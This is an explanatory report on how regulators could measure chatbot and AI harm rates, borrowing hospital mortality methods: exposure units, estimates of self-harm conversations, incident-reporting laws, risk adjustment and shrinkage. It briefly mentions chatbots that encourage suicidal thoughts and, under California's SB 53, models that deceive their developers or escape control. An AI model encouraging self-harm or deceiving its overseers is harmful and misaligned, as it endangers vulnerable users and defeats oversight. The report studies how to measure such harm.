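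Suppose a hospital's AI warning software runs during 10,000 patient stays in a year, and 20 of those patients come to harm. (These numbers are invented.)

| Unit of exposure | Number in the year | Patients harmed per 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Patient encounter | 10,000 | 20 |
| Assisted decision | 50,000 | 4 |
| Output | 2,000,000 | 0.1 |

The rate per output is the easiest to improve without helping anyone, because a hospital can halve it by setting the software to update its scores twice as often. Encounters are harder to inflate, and hospitals can roughly count them from existing data, but an encounter counts the same whether the software did nothing or the patient's diagnosis depended on it. Assisted decisions come closest to the point where the software affects care. Hospitals could count them if their electronic records flagged them, but most records don't.

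The choice of unit can reverse the ranking of two hospitals. Suppose a second hospital has 10 harmed patients in 10,000 stays, and its software produces 200,000 scores. Its harm rate is half the first hospital's per stay but five times as high per score.

Chatbots have the same problem. If a company gets its users to send twice as many messages and the number of incidents stays the same, its incidents per message halve, even though nobody is safer. Users may well be less safe, since Mengesha and colleagues note that models tend to behave less well in long conversations. Counting user-years, the unit for Deployers A and B, avoids this problem, but it gives someone who asks for a recipe once a month the same weight as someone who talks to the chatbot every night, so a regulator would probably want hours of use as well.

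### Estimating harm per conversation

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate both annual incidents and exposure from public data. They first defined exposure as the number of conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An incident is one of these conversations in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

No company publishes industry-wide counts of weekly American users, so the researchers estimated them from ChatGPT's figures. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers assumed that 18% of them were American, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the count up to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

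The researchers took the share of users who discuss suicide from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. (At the 900 million weekly users given in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), that would be about 1.35 million people a week.) Finally, the researchers multiplied by their estimated share of undesired replies, which fell from 60% to 8% in the second half of 2025.

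| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Harmful responses rose by about two thirds while relevant conversations tripled, so the number of harmful responses per relevant conversation fell by about 45%. Anyone who counted only the harmful responses would have concluded that chatbots were getting more dangerous.

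The inputs are uncertain. The 0.15% comes from an initial analysis in one month at one company, and the researchers applied it to two years and the whole industry. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly because the conversations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of users show these signs, and a detector catches half of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 0.15% of users, and two thirds of those will be false alarms.

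The 60% and 8% come from tests on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to draw out bad replies. OpenAI says that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high, perhaps by a lot.

The trend could still be right if the tests exaggerate by the same factor in both years. OpenAI's evidence on this is mixed. In its automated tests, undesired replies fell from 23% to 9% between the August and October versions of GPT-5, a drop of 61%, and it estimated a similar drop of 65% in real traffic. But clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o, the older default model, found only 52% fewer undesired answers, compared with the 87% drop from 60% to 8%. With the clinicians' figure, harm per conversation would have fallen by roughly 20% to 30% between the two years instead of 45%.

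Yearly totals also hide the changes within 2025. Based on the researchers' inputs, about four fifths of that year's harmful responses came before August, and December's total was roughly a fifth of July's and below the 2024 monthly average. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

To allow for uncertainty, they repeatedly drew each of the four totals at random from a range around its estimate, assuming that the harm totals could be off by a factor of two and the exposure totals by a factor of 1.5. The resulting weights were 58.6% for falling harm per conversation with growing use, 9.8% for rising harm per conversation, and 31.6% for no classification. These weights depend on rough guesses about the size of the errors, so they are best read as moderate support for an improvement.

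Even a perfect version of this study wouldn't measure excess harm. It counts harmful responses, not injuries, and most harmful responses presumably don't lead to an injury. It compares 2025 with 2024, when chatbots were already in wide use, so it can't show how many people would have been harmed without them. Because it pools every company, it can't identify a deployer that does worse than the rest.

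### What companies have to report

Better data would have to come from the companies, and several laws now require some reporting. The US crash-reporting order is the most useful for measurement. NHTSA says the companies it names must report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused injury or certain property damage. Some reports are due within five days and the rest monthly. One crash can appear several times because NHTSA can't always match reports from different companies.

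The order also covers driver-assistance systems, in which a person remains responsible for the driving, but fewer of their crashes must be reported. A revision removed the requirement to report crashes in which the car needed a tow but nobody went to hospital, no airbag went off and the car hit no pedestrian or cyclist. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected to the change. Reports would drop between the years before and after the revision even if the cars were just as dangerous.

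The order doesn't require standardised mileage. IIHS has asked NHTSA to add it.

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty to report serious incidents on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Under *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the duty passes to a deployer that can't reach the provider or gets no answer within 24 hours.

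These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amendment to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act that sets these dates doesn't name Article 73, but Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for incident reporting.

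Reports under Article 73 would also give a regulator the wrong count for an O/E ratio, because a provider has to report an incident only once it finds a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Hospital profiling counts every death, whoever was at fault, because the expected number includes deaths that no hospital could have prevented. Suppose Deployer B reported only the 60 incidents it thought its chatbot had caused. Against 40 expected from all causes, its ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.5. If it reported only 30, the ratio would be 0.75, and the chatbot would appear to reduce harm.

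California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which train the most powerful models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Gomez and colleagues put the catastrophic threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Deployer B's 100 incidents would almost certainly not qualify, because each is a separate harm.

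New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition but sets a 72-hour limit for reporting, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, says a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model; it does not list the number of users.

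None of these laws requires companies to report exposure alongside incidents, so they are of little use to a regulator calculating a rate, though they may well help officials respond to a disaster. Mengesha and colleagues add that neither state requires the reports to be public, and that nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine or publish the reports that different authorities receive.

### The minimum data for an O/E ratio

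To calculate a ratio for one deployer, a regulator would need at least:

- a written definition of an incident, with a rule for when repeated events count as one;
- the number of incidents among the deployer's users, whether or not anyone blames the AI, with dates and product versions;
- a description of how the deployer looked for incidents, and an estimate of the share it found;
- the exposure for the same period and places, in a unit the deployer can't easily inflate;
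- that exposure divided among groups with different risks, such as minors and adults;
- a baseline rate for each group, under the same definition and from a source that looks about as hard.

A chatbot company could take most of the exposure data from its own account records, though many users misstate their age. Incidents are harder to count, because the company often cannot tell that a user has died. Medicare similarly has to find out which patients died after leaving hospital, and it does so by checking its enrolment records for dates of death. A chatbot regulator could also try checking death records, but many users have given the company only an email address.

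## Adjusting for differences in users and uses

A chatbot that teenagers use for companionship will probably have more incidents than one that accountants use for spreadsheets, even if both are equally well made. Risk adjustment accounts for this difference in the expected number of incidents. For Deployers A and B, the invented chatbot companies, adjusting for age alone halves one company's ratio and leaves the other's unchanged.

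Suppose minors make up 20% of the general population in the example, and the regulator starts with no adjustment. The average baseline rate is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 incident per 10,000 user-years. At that rate, A's expected count is 1 incident and B's is 40, so A's O/E ratio is 5 and B's is 2.5. But minors account for 60% of A's use. Applying the separate baseline rates for minors and adults doubles A's expected count to 2 and lowers its ratio to 2.5. B's ratio stays at 2.5 because its share of minors matches the general population's.

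### Building the expected count

With two age groups, the expected count takes a few multiplications. Hospitals adjust for much more. Ash and colleagues mention about 28 characteristics per patient in Medicare's data. If each were a simple yes or no, there would be 268 million possible combinations, and nobody could calculate a death rate for each one. Medicare's national model therefore estimates each patient's risk by logistic regression:

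log(p / (1 − p)) = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

Here p is the patient's probability of dying, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. The x's are the patient's characteristics on arrival, and the α's are their weights, which are the same at every hospital. Each hospital has its own β, which is higher if its patients die more often than expected given their characteristics.

In the invented example, the adult baseline of 0.5 per 10,000 corresponds to log-odds of −9.90. Being a minor adds 1.79, which multiplies the odds by 6. Another characteristic that doubled the odds would add 0.69.

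To get a hospital's expected deaths, the statistician replaces its β with the average β, calculates p for each of its patients and adds up the results. Waymo's location-weighted benchmark applies a similar method to places instead of patients.

The model needs a β for each hospital even though the expected count doesn't use it. Suppose the chatbot companies with the most underage users are also the worst run. A model with no term for the company would count some of the harm caused by poor management as an effect of age. It would then overestimate the risk for minors and set those companies' expected counts too high, making the companies look better than they are. Ash and colleagues wanted Medicare to do more to prevent this kind of confusion between patient and hospital effects.

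### Why O/E ratios don't rank deployers

Statisticians call this method indirect standardisation. It applies standard rates to the deployer's users. Direct standardisation applies the deployer's rates to a standard population, then divides the resulting number of incidents by the number that population would have at the standard rates.

The two methods can give different results. Suppose we change the example so that, at both A and B, minors are harmed at three times the baseline rate and adults at the baseline rate.

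| Invented variation | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per 10,000 user-years, minors (baseline 3) | 9 | 9 |
| Incidents per 10,000 user-years, adults (baseline 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of use by minors | 60% | 20% |
| Average incidents a year | 5.6 | 88 |
| Expected incidents | 2 | 40 |
| O/E ratio (indirect) | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Ratio by direct standardisation, 20% minors | 2.2 | 2.2 |

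A user of any given age is equally safe with either company, yet A has the worse O/E ratio. The O/E ratio is an average of the ratios in each group, weighted by each group's share of the expected incidents. Minors account for 90% of A's expected incidents and 60% of B's, so A's ratio is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 and B's is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. If both companies tripled the risk for adults too, both ratios would be 3.

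Even if A were 10% safer than B for both minors and adults, its ratio would still be worse, at 2.5. So an O/E ratio can show that a company's users come to more harm than the baseline predicts, but ranking companies by their ratios may put them in the wrong order. Ash and colleagues consider comparisons between hospitals invalid unless their patients' risks nearly match.

Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, measured how much this matters in practice. They took 61 Dutch hospitals and recalculated each one's ratio as if it had a different mix of patients, while keeping its observed and expected death rates in each group the same. (Hospital ratios are usually multiplied by 100, so 120 means 20% more deaths than expected.)

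Giving every hospital the national average share of urgent admissions changed the ratios by between −2.6% and +5.5%, and no hospital moved between the categories of better than expected, as expected and worse than expected. The mix of other illnesses mattered more. Giving every hospital the average mix moved eight of them to a different category. Most of those eight ratios changed by only a few points, but one rose from 95 to 123, and that hospital's rank fell from 23rd to 57th. Of the 61 hospitals, 35 would have changed category if given the mix of illnesses at one or more of the others.

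Pouw and colleagues changed only one characteristic at a time, so the full effect may be larger. They suggest comparing only hospitals with similar patients. AI deployers probably differ from each other more than Dutch hospitals do, since a homework helper and a companion app may share few kinds of user. The swaps between individual hospitals therefore seem a better guide for AI deployers than the mild results from the national average.

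Direct standardisation avoids this bias, but it needs a reliable rate for every group at every deployer. In the original example, A had 2 incidents among minors and 3 among adults. Adults accounted for only 4,000 of its user-years, so the adult rate was 7.5 per 10,000. Direct standardisation applies that rate to a population that is 80% adult. A's ratio is then 6.7, but it would be 4.7 with one fewer adult incident.

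The method does even worse when a group is empty. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, give the example of a hospital that admits no children and whose death rates for adults and for the elderly are both 20% higher than another hospital's. Because the missing children contribute no deaths, its standardised rate is 12 per 100, against 15 for the better hospital. Rescaling the weights of the other groups raises the rate to 16, which still understates the difference. In English data with over 5,000 combinations of characteristics, each of 146 hospitals had some combinations with no patients.

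Nicholl and colleagues propose sorting patients by predicted risk instead, into about ten bands with similar numbers of deaths, and then standardising directly across the bands. In the English data, two of the eight worst hospitals under conventional direct standardisation were not among the worst 40 under the new method. Its results were very close to the ordinary O/E ratios, which suggests the bias in those ratios was small there. But the method needs enough patients in each band to calculate a rate, and a regulator could learn little from A's 5 incidents split across ten bands.

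### When a recorded risk means different things

Risk adjustment also assumes that a recorded characteristic carries the same risk everywhere. Statisticians call this assumption the constant-risk fallacy. Suppose 5% of people have been through a mental health crisis, and they are ten times as likely as others to come to harm. Deployer A's records show such a crisis for 20% of its users. Adjusting for this raises A's expected count from 2 to about 3.9 and lowers its ratio of observed to expected counts from 2.5 to 1.3.

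If A attracts people with troubled histories, the adjustment is correct. But A's users may be no different from anyone else's, and A may flag more of them only because its sign-up form asks five questions about mental health where other companies ask none. Then many of the people it flags have milder problems and a lower risk than the model assumes, and the adjustment wrongly cuts A's excess from 3 incidents to about 1.1. A regulator can't tell from the flags alone which is true.

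Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) looked for this problem in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, a study of four English hospitals whose ratios ranged from 88 to 140. They checked whether each risk factor had the same relation to mortality at every hospital. The relation varied considerably for two factors, an index of other illnesses and whether the admission was an emergency. Differences in how hospitals recorded illnesses and admitted patients could explain this variation. Mohammed and colleagues called both factors "unsafe for case mix adjustment", because including them might increase the bias that adjustment is supposed to remove.

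The unit that produced the ratios disagreed, replying in *Monitoring mortality* (Aylin, Bottle and Jarman, 2009) that the problem matters only to the extent that it changes hospitals' ratios. Later evidence gives this view some support. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010* cites a finding that leaving patients' other illnesses out of the adjustment altogether moved the ratio by more than 5 points at only 16% of hospital trusts. *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (2012), by the researchers behind England's national index, found little evidence that including interactions between risk factors mattered.

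The fallacy is real, but it seems to have changed the ratio only modestly for most English hospitals. The problem could easily be worse for chatbot companies, because they have no common definition of a vulnerable user, whereas hospitals share a standard list of diagnoses.

It is safer to adjust for measurements than for labels. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients, where a hospital records one as a stroke and the other as a faint. A model that uses the diagnosis assigns them different risks, even though their blood test results would normally be the same. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot might be a short standard questionnaire that every company gives its users at sign-up, although people may not answer it honestly.

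### A change in record-keeping

A change in a deployer's record-keeping can also change its expected count. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) examines an English hospital trust whose mortality ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. Most of the rise came from one of its two hospitals, the Princess Royal, where the ratio rose from 105 to 130.

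Separate monthly plots of observed and expected deaths showed that deaths at the Princess Royal had stayed fairly stable while expected deaths had fallen. If deaths are constant, a rise in the mortality ratio from 105 to 130 implies a 19% drop in expected deaths. Either the hospital was admitting healthier patients who died as often as the sicker patients before them, or its records made patients look healthier than they were.

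The evidence suggested that record-keeping had changed, rather than patients' health or care. Staff were recording fewer additional diagnoses per patient, which lowered patients' scores on the index of other illnesses. But patients' average age had barely changed and they were staying in hospital longer, which would be odd if they were healthier. The trust also reviewed case notes and found no significant concerns about care.

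Record-keeping may not fully explain the Princess Royal's rise. At the trust's other hospital, the ratio rose from 95 to 110 even though staff there had begun to record more diagnoses, which should have lowered it. Mohammed and Stevens accept that they can't easily say how much of the Princess Royal's rise was an artefact.

The same thing could happen to a chatbot company that estimates its users' ages with software. Suppose B installs a new version that classifies 30% of use as by minors instead of 20%. Its expected count rises from 40 to 50 and its ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.0, with the same users and the same 100 incidents. A regulator can catch this by asking for the observed and expected counts separately and for the date of any change in how the company classifies users. (Companies could also do it on purpose, as some hospitals have.)

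### What not to adjust for

An expected count should adjust only for what was true of people before the provider could affect them. Ash and colleagues give the example of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood. Shock strongly predicts death, but a patient who goes into shock after admission may have done so because of poor care. Adjusting for shock would then hide the harm the hospital had caused. They rule out infections caught in hospital and length of stay for the same reason.

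With chatbots, the most tempting mistake is to adjust for heavy use. Suppose, ignoring age for simplicity, that light users have 0.4 incidents per 10,000 user-years and heavy users have 6.4. If 10% of people would be heavy users of an ordinary service, the average is 1 per 10,000, and the expected count for B's 400,000 user-years is 40. But B designed its chatbot to keep people talking, and 35% of its users have become heavy users, so its average is 2.5 per 10,000, or 100 incidents. A model that adjusts for heavy use raises the expected count to 100, which lowers B's ratio from 2.5 to 1.0 and removes all 60 excess incidents, even though B's design caused them.

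Dividing incidents by hours of use can also hide B's excess harm. If heavy users spend sixteen times as many hours as light users, B's rate per hour equals the normal rate. A rate per hour still helps show when harm happens, but a regulator also needs a rate per user to tell whether B harms people.

Some people use a chatbot heavily because they were already lonely or unwell. Failing to adjust for heavy use then makes the company look worse than it is. The best remedy is to measure both conditions at sign-up. Use in the first few days might serve as a rough substitute, since the product has had less time to change people's habits.

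A Dutch hospital study illustrates another flaw in total use. Van den Bosch, Kelder and Wagner (2011), in *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients*, grouped 240,662 patients by number of admissions over five years. Patients admitted once had a mortality ratio of 127, and those admitted more than 20 times had a ratio of 35. The researchers concluded that the model should include the number of admissions.

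Adjusting for a patient's total admissions seems a mistake, because the total is known only at the end. Patients who die during their first admission all fall in the group admitted once, while patients reach the top group only by surviving at least 20 admissions. Van den Bosch and colleagues instead grouped admissions by whether they were a patient's first, second, and so on, which a hospital could know at the time. The ratios were then all between 90 and 99. Similarly, a chatbot user who dies in March will have a low total for the year, so adjusting for yearly totals would make light use look dangerous.

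Adjusting for membership of a social group raises a different problem. If patients from a minority die more often, adjusting for race raises the number of deaths expected at hospitals that treat many of them. This may avoid penalising those hospitals for whom they serve, but it may also hide worse care for minority patients. Ash and colleagues treat the choice of whether to adjust as a policy decision for Medicare, not a statistical one.

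Whether to adjust an AI deployer's results for a user characteristic such as language depends partly on the baseline. Suppose every chatbot handles a crisis worse in Spanish than in English. If the baseline is other deployers, adjusting for language treats the worse service as normal, and a company with many Spanish speakers can score 1.0, meaning no excess harm, while serving them worse than its English speakers. With a no-AI baseline, the adjustment removes only differences that would exist without chatbots. If there are enough incidents, a regulator could also publish separate results for each language so that the adjustment doesn't hide the gap.

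### What deployers know about their users

A chatbot company typically knows a user's stated age, country, language and payment history, along with everything the user has typed. It usually doesn't know about diagnoses, past suicide attempts, medication or family circumstances unless the user mentions them. These would be among the most useful characteristics for predicting self-harm.

Conversations provide some of the missing information about users' prior risk, but most of it comes after the AI could have influenced them. If a user first talks about suicide in the sixth month, the previous five months of use may have contributed, so analysts can't safely use that disclosure to calculate the expected number of incidents. A user's first conversation is a better guide, although not everyone confides in a chatbot on the first day.

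Privacy restricts how a company can use the information it has. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, health data are a special category that a company may process only with explicit consent or on one of a few other listed grounds. Sending every user's history to a regulator would be hard to justify in any case.

Companies may not need to share individual users' records, since an O/E ratio requires only totals. A regulator could publish the risk model's weights and have each company calculate its users' risks on its own computers and report the sum. Inspectors would then audit a sample. Estimating the weights would still require individual records, perhaps from a research study with volunteers.

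American transplant centres offer a partial precedent. A government contractor with access to patient records publishes each centre's observed and expected outcomes every quarter. *Robust Privacy-Preserving Models for Cluster-Level Confounding* (Hartman and He, 2023) shows how to adjust these totals further without seeing any patient's record, for example to account for the local supply of donor organs. However, Ash and colleagues warn that publishing low counts might identify individuals, and A has only 2 incidents among minors.

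Adjustment can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, but an analyst can calculate how large such a difference would have to be to explain the whole excess. If a past crisis makes harm ten times as likely and 5% of people have had one, then 29% of B's users would need to have had one to account for its ratio of 2.5. That is possible for a companion app but hard to believe for a general-purpose chatbot.

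Hartman and He instead estimate the size of such differences from the spread of results across centres. If the expected counts captured everything except chance, centres with ordinary care would differ from them by about one standard deviation. A wider spread is a sign of unmeasured differences, so their method requires a larger excess before it flags a centre. If such differences typically raised or lowered a company's rate by about 30%, their formula would reduce B's excess from 9.5 standard deviations to about 4, and A's from 2.1 to about 1.8. B's excess would shrink more because chance matters less in a large count, so unmeasured differences would be the main source of error. The method needs many comparable providers to estimate the spread, and the chatbot industry has few.

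### Machine-learned adjustment

Logistic regression in its simple form assumes that each characteristic adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Real risks may combine in more complicated ways. Ash and colleagues advised Medicare to test more flexible methods, such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

In *Leveraging Neural Networks to Profile Health Care Providers* (2024), Wu, Li and colleagues replaced the sum of weighted characteristics with a neural network and kept a separate term for each provider. They wanted to compare dialysis centres in 2020, when the effect of COVID-19 on patients' chances of returning to hospital kept changing. In simulations with complicated risks, the network correctly predicted about 75% of outcomes, compared with about 70% for ordinary logistic regression. When the simulated risks followed the simple weighted-sum form, the network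 did no better and sometimes slightly worse.

In those simulations, a person with average characteristics had a 27% chance of the outcome, and even the smallest data set had about 5,000 people and well over a thousand events. A and B have only 105 incidents between them, so a flexible model would probably fit the peculiarities of particular cases.

A more accurate prediction isn't necessarily a better adjustment. A neural network trained on everything in a company's logs will use long late-night sessions and repeated crisis-line prompts to predict harm. Including them would improve its accuracy, but it would also count harm from any dependence the company had created as expected harm. The network might even identify a user's company from features that only one product has, and the expected count would then include that company's excess. Someone has to decide which characteristics to allow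 before training starts, using criteria other than accuracy.

Companies can also pick an adjustment model that gives a flattering result. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates*, a systematic review, found only six studies that had recalculated death rates with different adjustment methods. It recommends this check routinely because a hospital that looks bad under one method may look ordinary under another.

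For rare harms, simply dividing the data into groups may work better than any model. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* monitored how many newborn babies had low Apgar scores, a quick measure of a baby's condition after birth. Its risk model fitted poorly, and because low scores were uncommon, its errors could have hidden real changes. The study dropped the model and tracked first-time mothers separately from mothers who had given birth before. This left fewer births in each group, which made small changes harder to detect.

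## Estimating a deployer's rate from few incidents

Deployer A, one of the two invented chatbot companies, had five incidents, which gives it an O/E ratio of 2.5. With one incident fewer the ratio would be 2.0, and with one more it would be 3.0. Risk adjustment can't remove this effect of chance.

Suppose a regulator ranks a few hundred deployers by their ratios for one year. If their true rates are similar, most of those at the top and bottom will be small companies that had bad or good luck, respectively. The next year they will tend to move back toward the middle, as most of California's outlying hospitals did in 1987. Shrinkage allows for this in advance by pulling ratios toward an average, with the least certain ratios pulled the most.

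### The gamma-Poisson model

Let θ be a deployer's true ratio, meaning the O/E ratio it would have in the long run if its product and users stayed the same. The simplest model for shrinkage makes two assumptions. The observed count O follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ × E, where E is the expected count. And θ varies between deployers according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over the positive numbers. If the average of θ is 1, the height of the curve is proportional to

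θ^(a−1) × e^(−aθ)

The parameter *a*, which statisticians call the prior strength, controls how tightly the true ratios cluster, because their standard deviation is 1/√*a*. If the standard deviation is 0.3, then *a* = 1/0.3² ≈ 11.1, and about 95% of deployers have true ratios between 0.5 and 1.7.

Bayes' rule updates this curve for a particular deployer by multiplying it by the Poisson probability of that deployer's count, which is proportional to θ^O × e^(−Eθ). The product is

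θ^(a+O−1) × e^(−(a+E)θ)

This is another gamma distribution, and its mean is the shrunken estimate:

estimate = (a + O) / (a + E)

The estimate is (11.1 + 5) / (11.1 + 2) ≈ 1.23 for A and (11.1 + 100) / (11.1 + 40) ≈ 2.17 for B, even though both have an O/E ratio of 2.5. Across thousands of deployers with 2 expected incidents and 5 observed, the true ratios would average about 1.23, because many of those deployers would have ordinary rates and a high count by chance.

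The formula works as if every deployer started out with 11.1 incidents where 11.1 were expected, and then added its own record. It is also a weighted average of the deployer's own ratio and 1:

estimate = w × (O/E) + (1 − w) × 1, where w = E / (E + a)

The weight on a deployer's own data is 15% for A and 78% for B. This weight depends on the expected count, not the observed one, so a good record gets the same weight as a bad one. If A had no incidents, its estimate would be 0.85 rather than 0.

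Insurers have used this weight for decades to decide how much a customer's own claims should affect the premium. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies their method, credibility theory, to driverless cars. The theory gives a customer's own record the weight w / (w + K), where w is the customer's exposure and K is the variance of results within a customer's record divided by the variance between customers. If we measure exposure in expected incidents, the gamma-Poisson model has an average variance of 1 within a record and a variance of 1/a between deployers, so K equals a and the two weights are identical.

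### The probability of a serious excess

An estimate of 1.23 could mean that A is almost certainly a little worse than the baseline, or that A is probably fine but might be much worse. The updated gamma distribution can distinguish these cases. The probability that the true ratio exceeds a threshold t is the area under the curve to the right of t. In Excel, the probability that A's ratio exceeds 1.5 is 1−GAMMA.DIST(1.5, 16.11, 1/13.11, TRUE).

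| Probability that the true ratio exceeds | Before any data | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 46% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 2.0 | 0.3% | 1% | 80% |

A's five incidents triple the probability that its true ratio is above 1.5, but only to 18%. That might justify a letter asking A how it handles users in crisis, though it would be a weak basis for a fine.

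Ash and colleagues recommended publishing probabilities of this kind. Congress had told Medicare to penalise any hospital with a readmission ratio above 1.0, whatever its size. Medicare therefore had to treat a hospital with 11 readmissions where 10 were expected the same as one with 110 where 100 were expected. If true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3, the probability that the true ratio exceeds 1 is about 56% for the first hospital and 82% for the second. One suggestion from Ash and colleagues was to charge each hospital that percentage of the full penalty.

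### Medicare's predicted-over-expected ratio

Medicare builds shrinkage into its logistic regression by assuming that the hospitals' own terms, the β's, come from a normal distribution:

βᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the average hospital's term, and τ measures how much hospitals differ after risk adjustment. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model because it has one layer for patients and another for hospitals. The estimate of each βᵢ lies between μ and the value we would get from that hospital's data alone, and it is close to μ when the hospital has few patients.

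Medicare still calculates expected deaths with the average term μ. It then repeats the sum with the hospital's own βᵢ to get the number of "predicted" deaths, divides predicted by expected, and multiplies the ratio by the national death rate. The predicted number is a steadier substitute for the observed count, though its name confuses people because it suggests a forecast.

Ash and colleagues defend the substitution with the example of a hospital that admits two heart-attack patients. Its observed death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The national rate is about 16%, and almost every hospital's true rate is between 5% and 25%, so all three are almost certainly wrong. Such small caseloads are common. In 2006 the median hospital had 15 Medicare heart-attack patients in the readmission data, and a quarter had fewer than 5. Medicare pools three years of data, but many hospitals still have very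 few cases.

Hospitals still receive figures of this type. Medicare's July 2026 reports for them include risk-standardised 30-day death rates (Quality Reporting Center, 2026).

### Are small hospitals really average?

A hospital with hardly any patients gets a ratio close to 1.0 from Medicare's model. This is misleading if small hospitals are worse than large ones, as they seem to be for heart attacks. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined 208,157 Medicare heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that the model significantly understated deaths at the small ones. Adding the number of heart-attack patients each hospital treats improved the predictions.

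George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) later asked, in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, whether the average performance of small hospitals was "a discovery or an assumption". They fitted Medicare's model to two years of heart-attack data and used it to predict deaths over the next six months. No small hospital had enough patients for a meaningful test of its own predictions, so they tested the predictions for small hospitals as a group.

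The quietest fifth of hospitals had 1,302 patients in those six months. The researchers matched each of them with five similar patients at the busiest fifth, because patients at the quietest hospitals were 84 years old on average, compared with 78 at the busiest.

| Deaths within 30 days | Small hospitals | Similar patients at large hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted by Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
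| Predicted when the model includes volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Medicare's model predicted about 68 fewer deaths than the 369 that occurred at the small hospitals. It also shrank a gap of 8.5 percentage points to 1.5. The matching can't account for unrecorded illnesses, so part of the gap may reflect sicker patients rather than worse care. But the model used the same records, and its predictions were still wrong.

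George and colleagues' remedy is to shrink a small hospital's estimate toward the average of hospitals with similar volume, rather than the average of all hospitals. Their fullest model also accounts for the number of nurses and trainee doctors per bed and whether the hospital can perform heart procedures.

This is consistent with the rule that an expected count must ignore the hospital's own features, because the expected count is still that of a typical hospital with the same patients. Only the estimate of the hospital's own performance changes, so a small hospital can now have a ratio well above 1.0 if similar hospitals do badly.

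Ash and colleagues thought Medicare should seriously consider such targets, but they had doubts about basing them on volume. A good small hospital would be rated worse because other small hospitals did badly. Quality may also affect volume, if patients avoid hospitals with bad reputations. A high death rate at small hospitals might also mean that the risk adjustment works poorly for their patients. They preferred features such as the number of beds, or volume from an earlier period.

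The first objection seems the most serious to me when the result is a public label. Medicare's model rated all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume as average. George and colleagues' fullest model rated 906 of them as having high mortality. Many of those hospitals had too few patients for their own records to justify any label, so most of the evidence against them came from other hospitals. George and colleagues acknowledge that a small hospital that is better than its peers may be unable to overcome their poor results.

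That may be acceptable in advice to patients. Silber, Satopää and colleagues (2016) compared Medicare's assumptions with an expanded model to help the public choose a hospital. Someone having a heart attack should prefer the hospital with the better odds, even if the comparison is unfair to the other hospital. A regulator deciding on a penalty has to care more about whether this hospital did anything wrong.

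Some evidence also suggests that the problem is limited to the smallest hospitals. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings By Focusing On The Association* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020) compared both kinds of target using 115,084 heart-valve operations at 1,166 hospitals. Hospitals with fewer than 25 cases had a combined O/E ratio of 1.90, but their median ratio under Medicare's method was 1.02. On a scale of one to five stars, the two methods gave different ratings to 29% of these hospitals and 8% to 11% of larger ones. Glance and colleagues concluded that Medicare's method doesn't distort the star ratings above 25 cases, the minimum Medicare requires before it publishes a rating.

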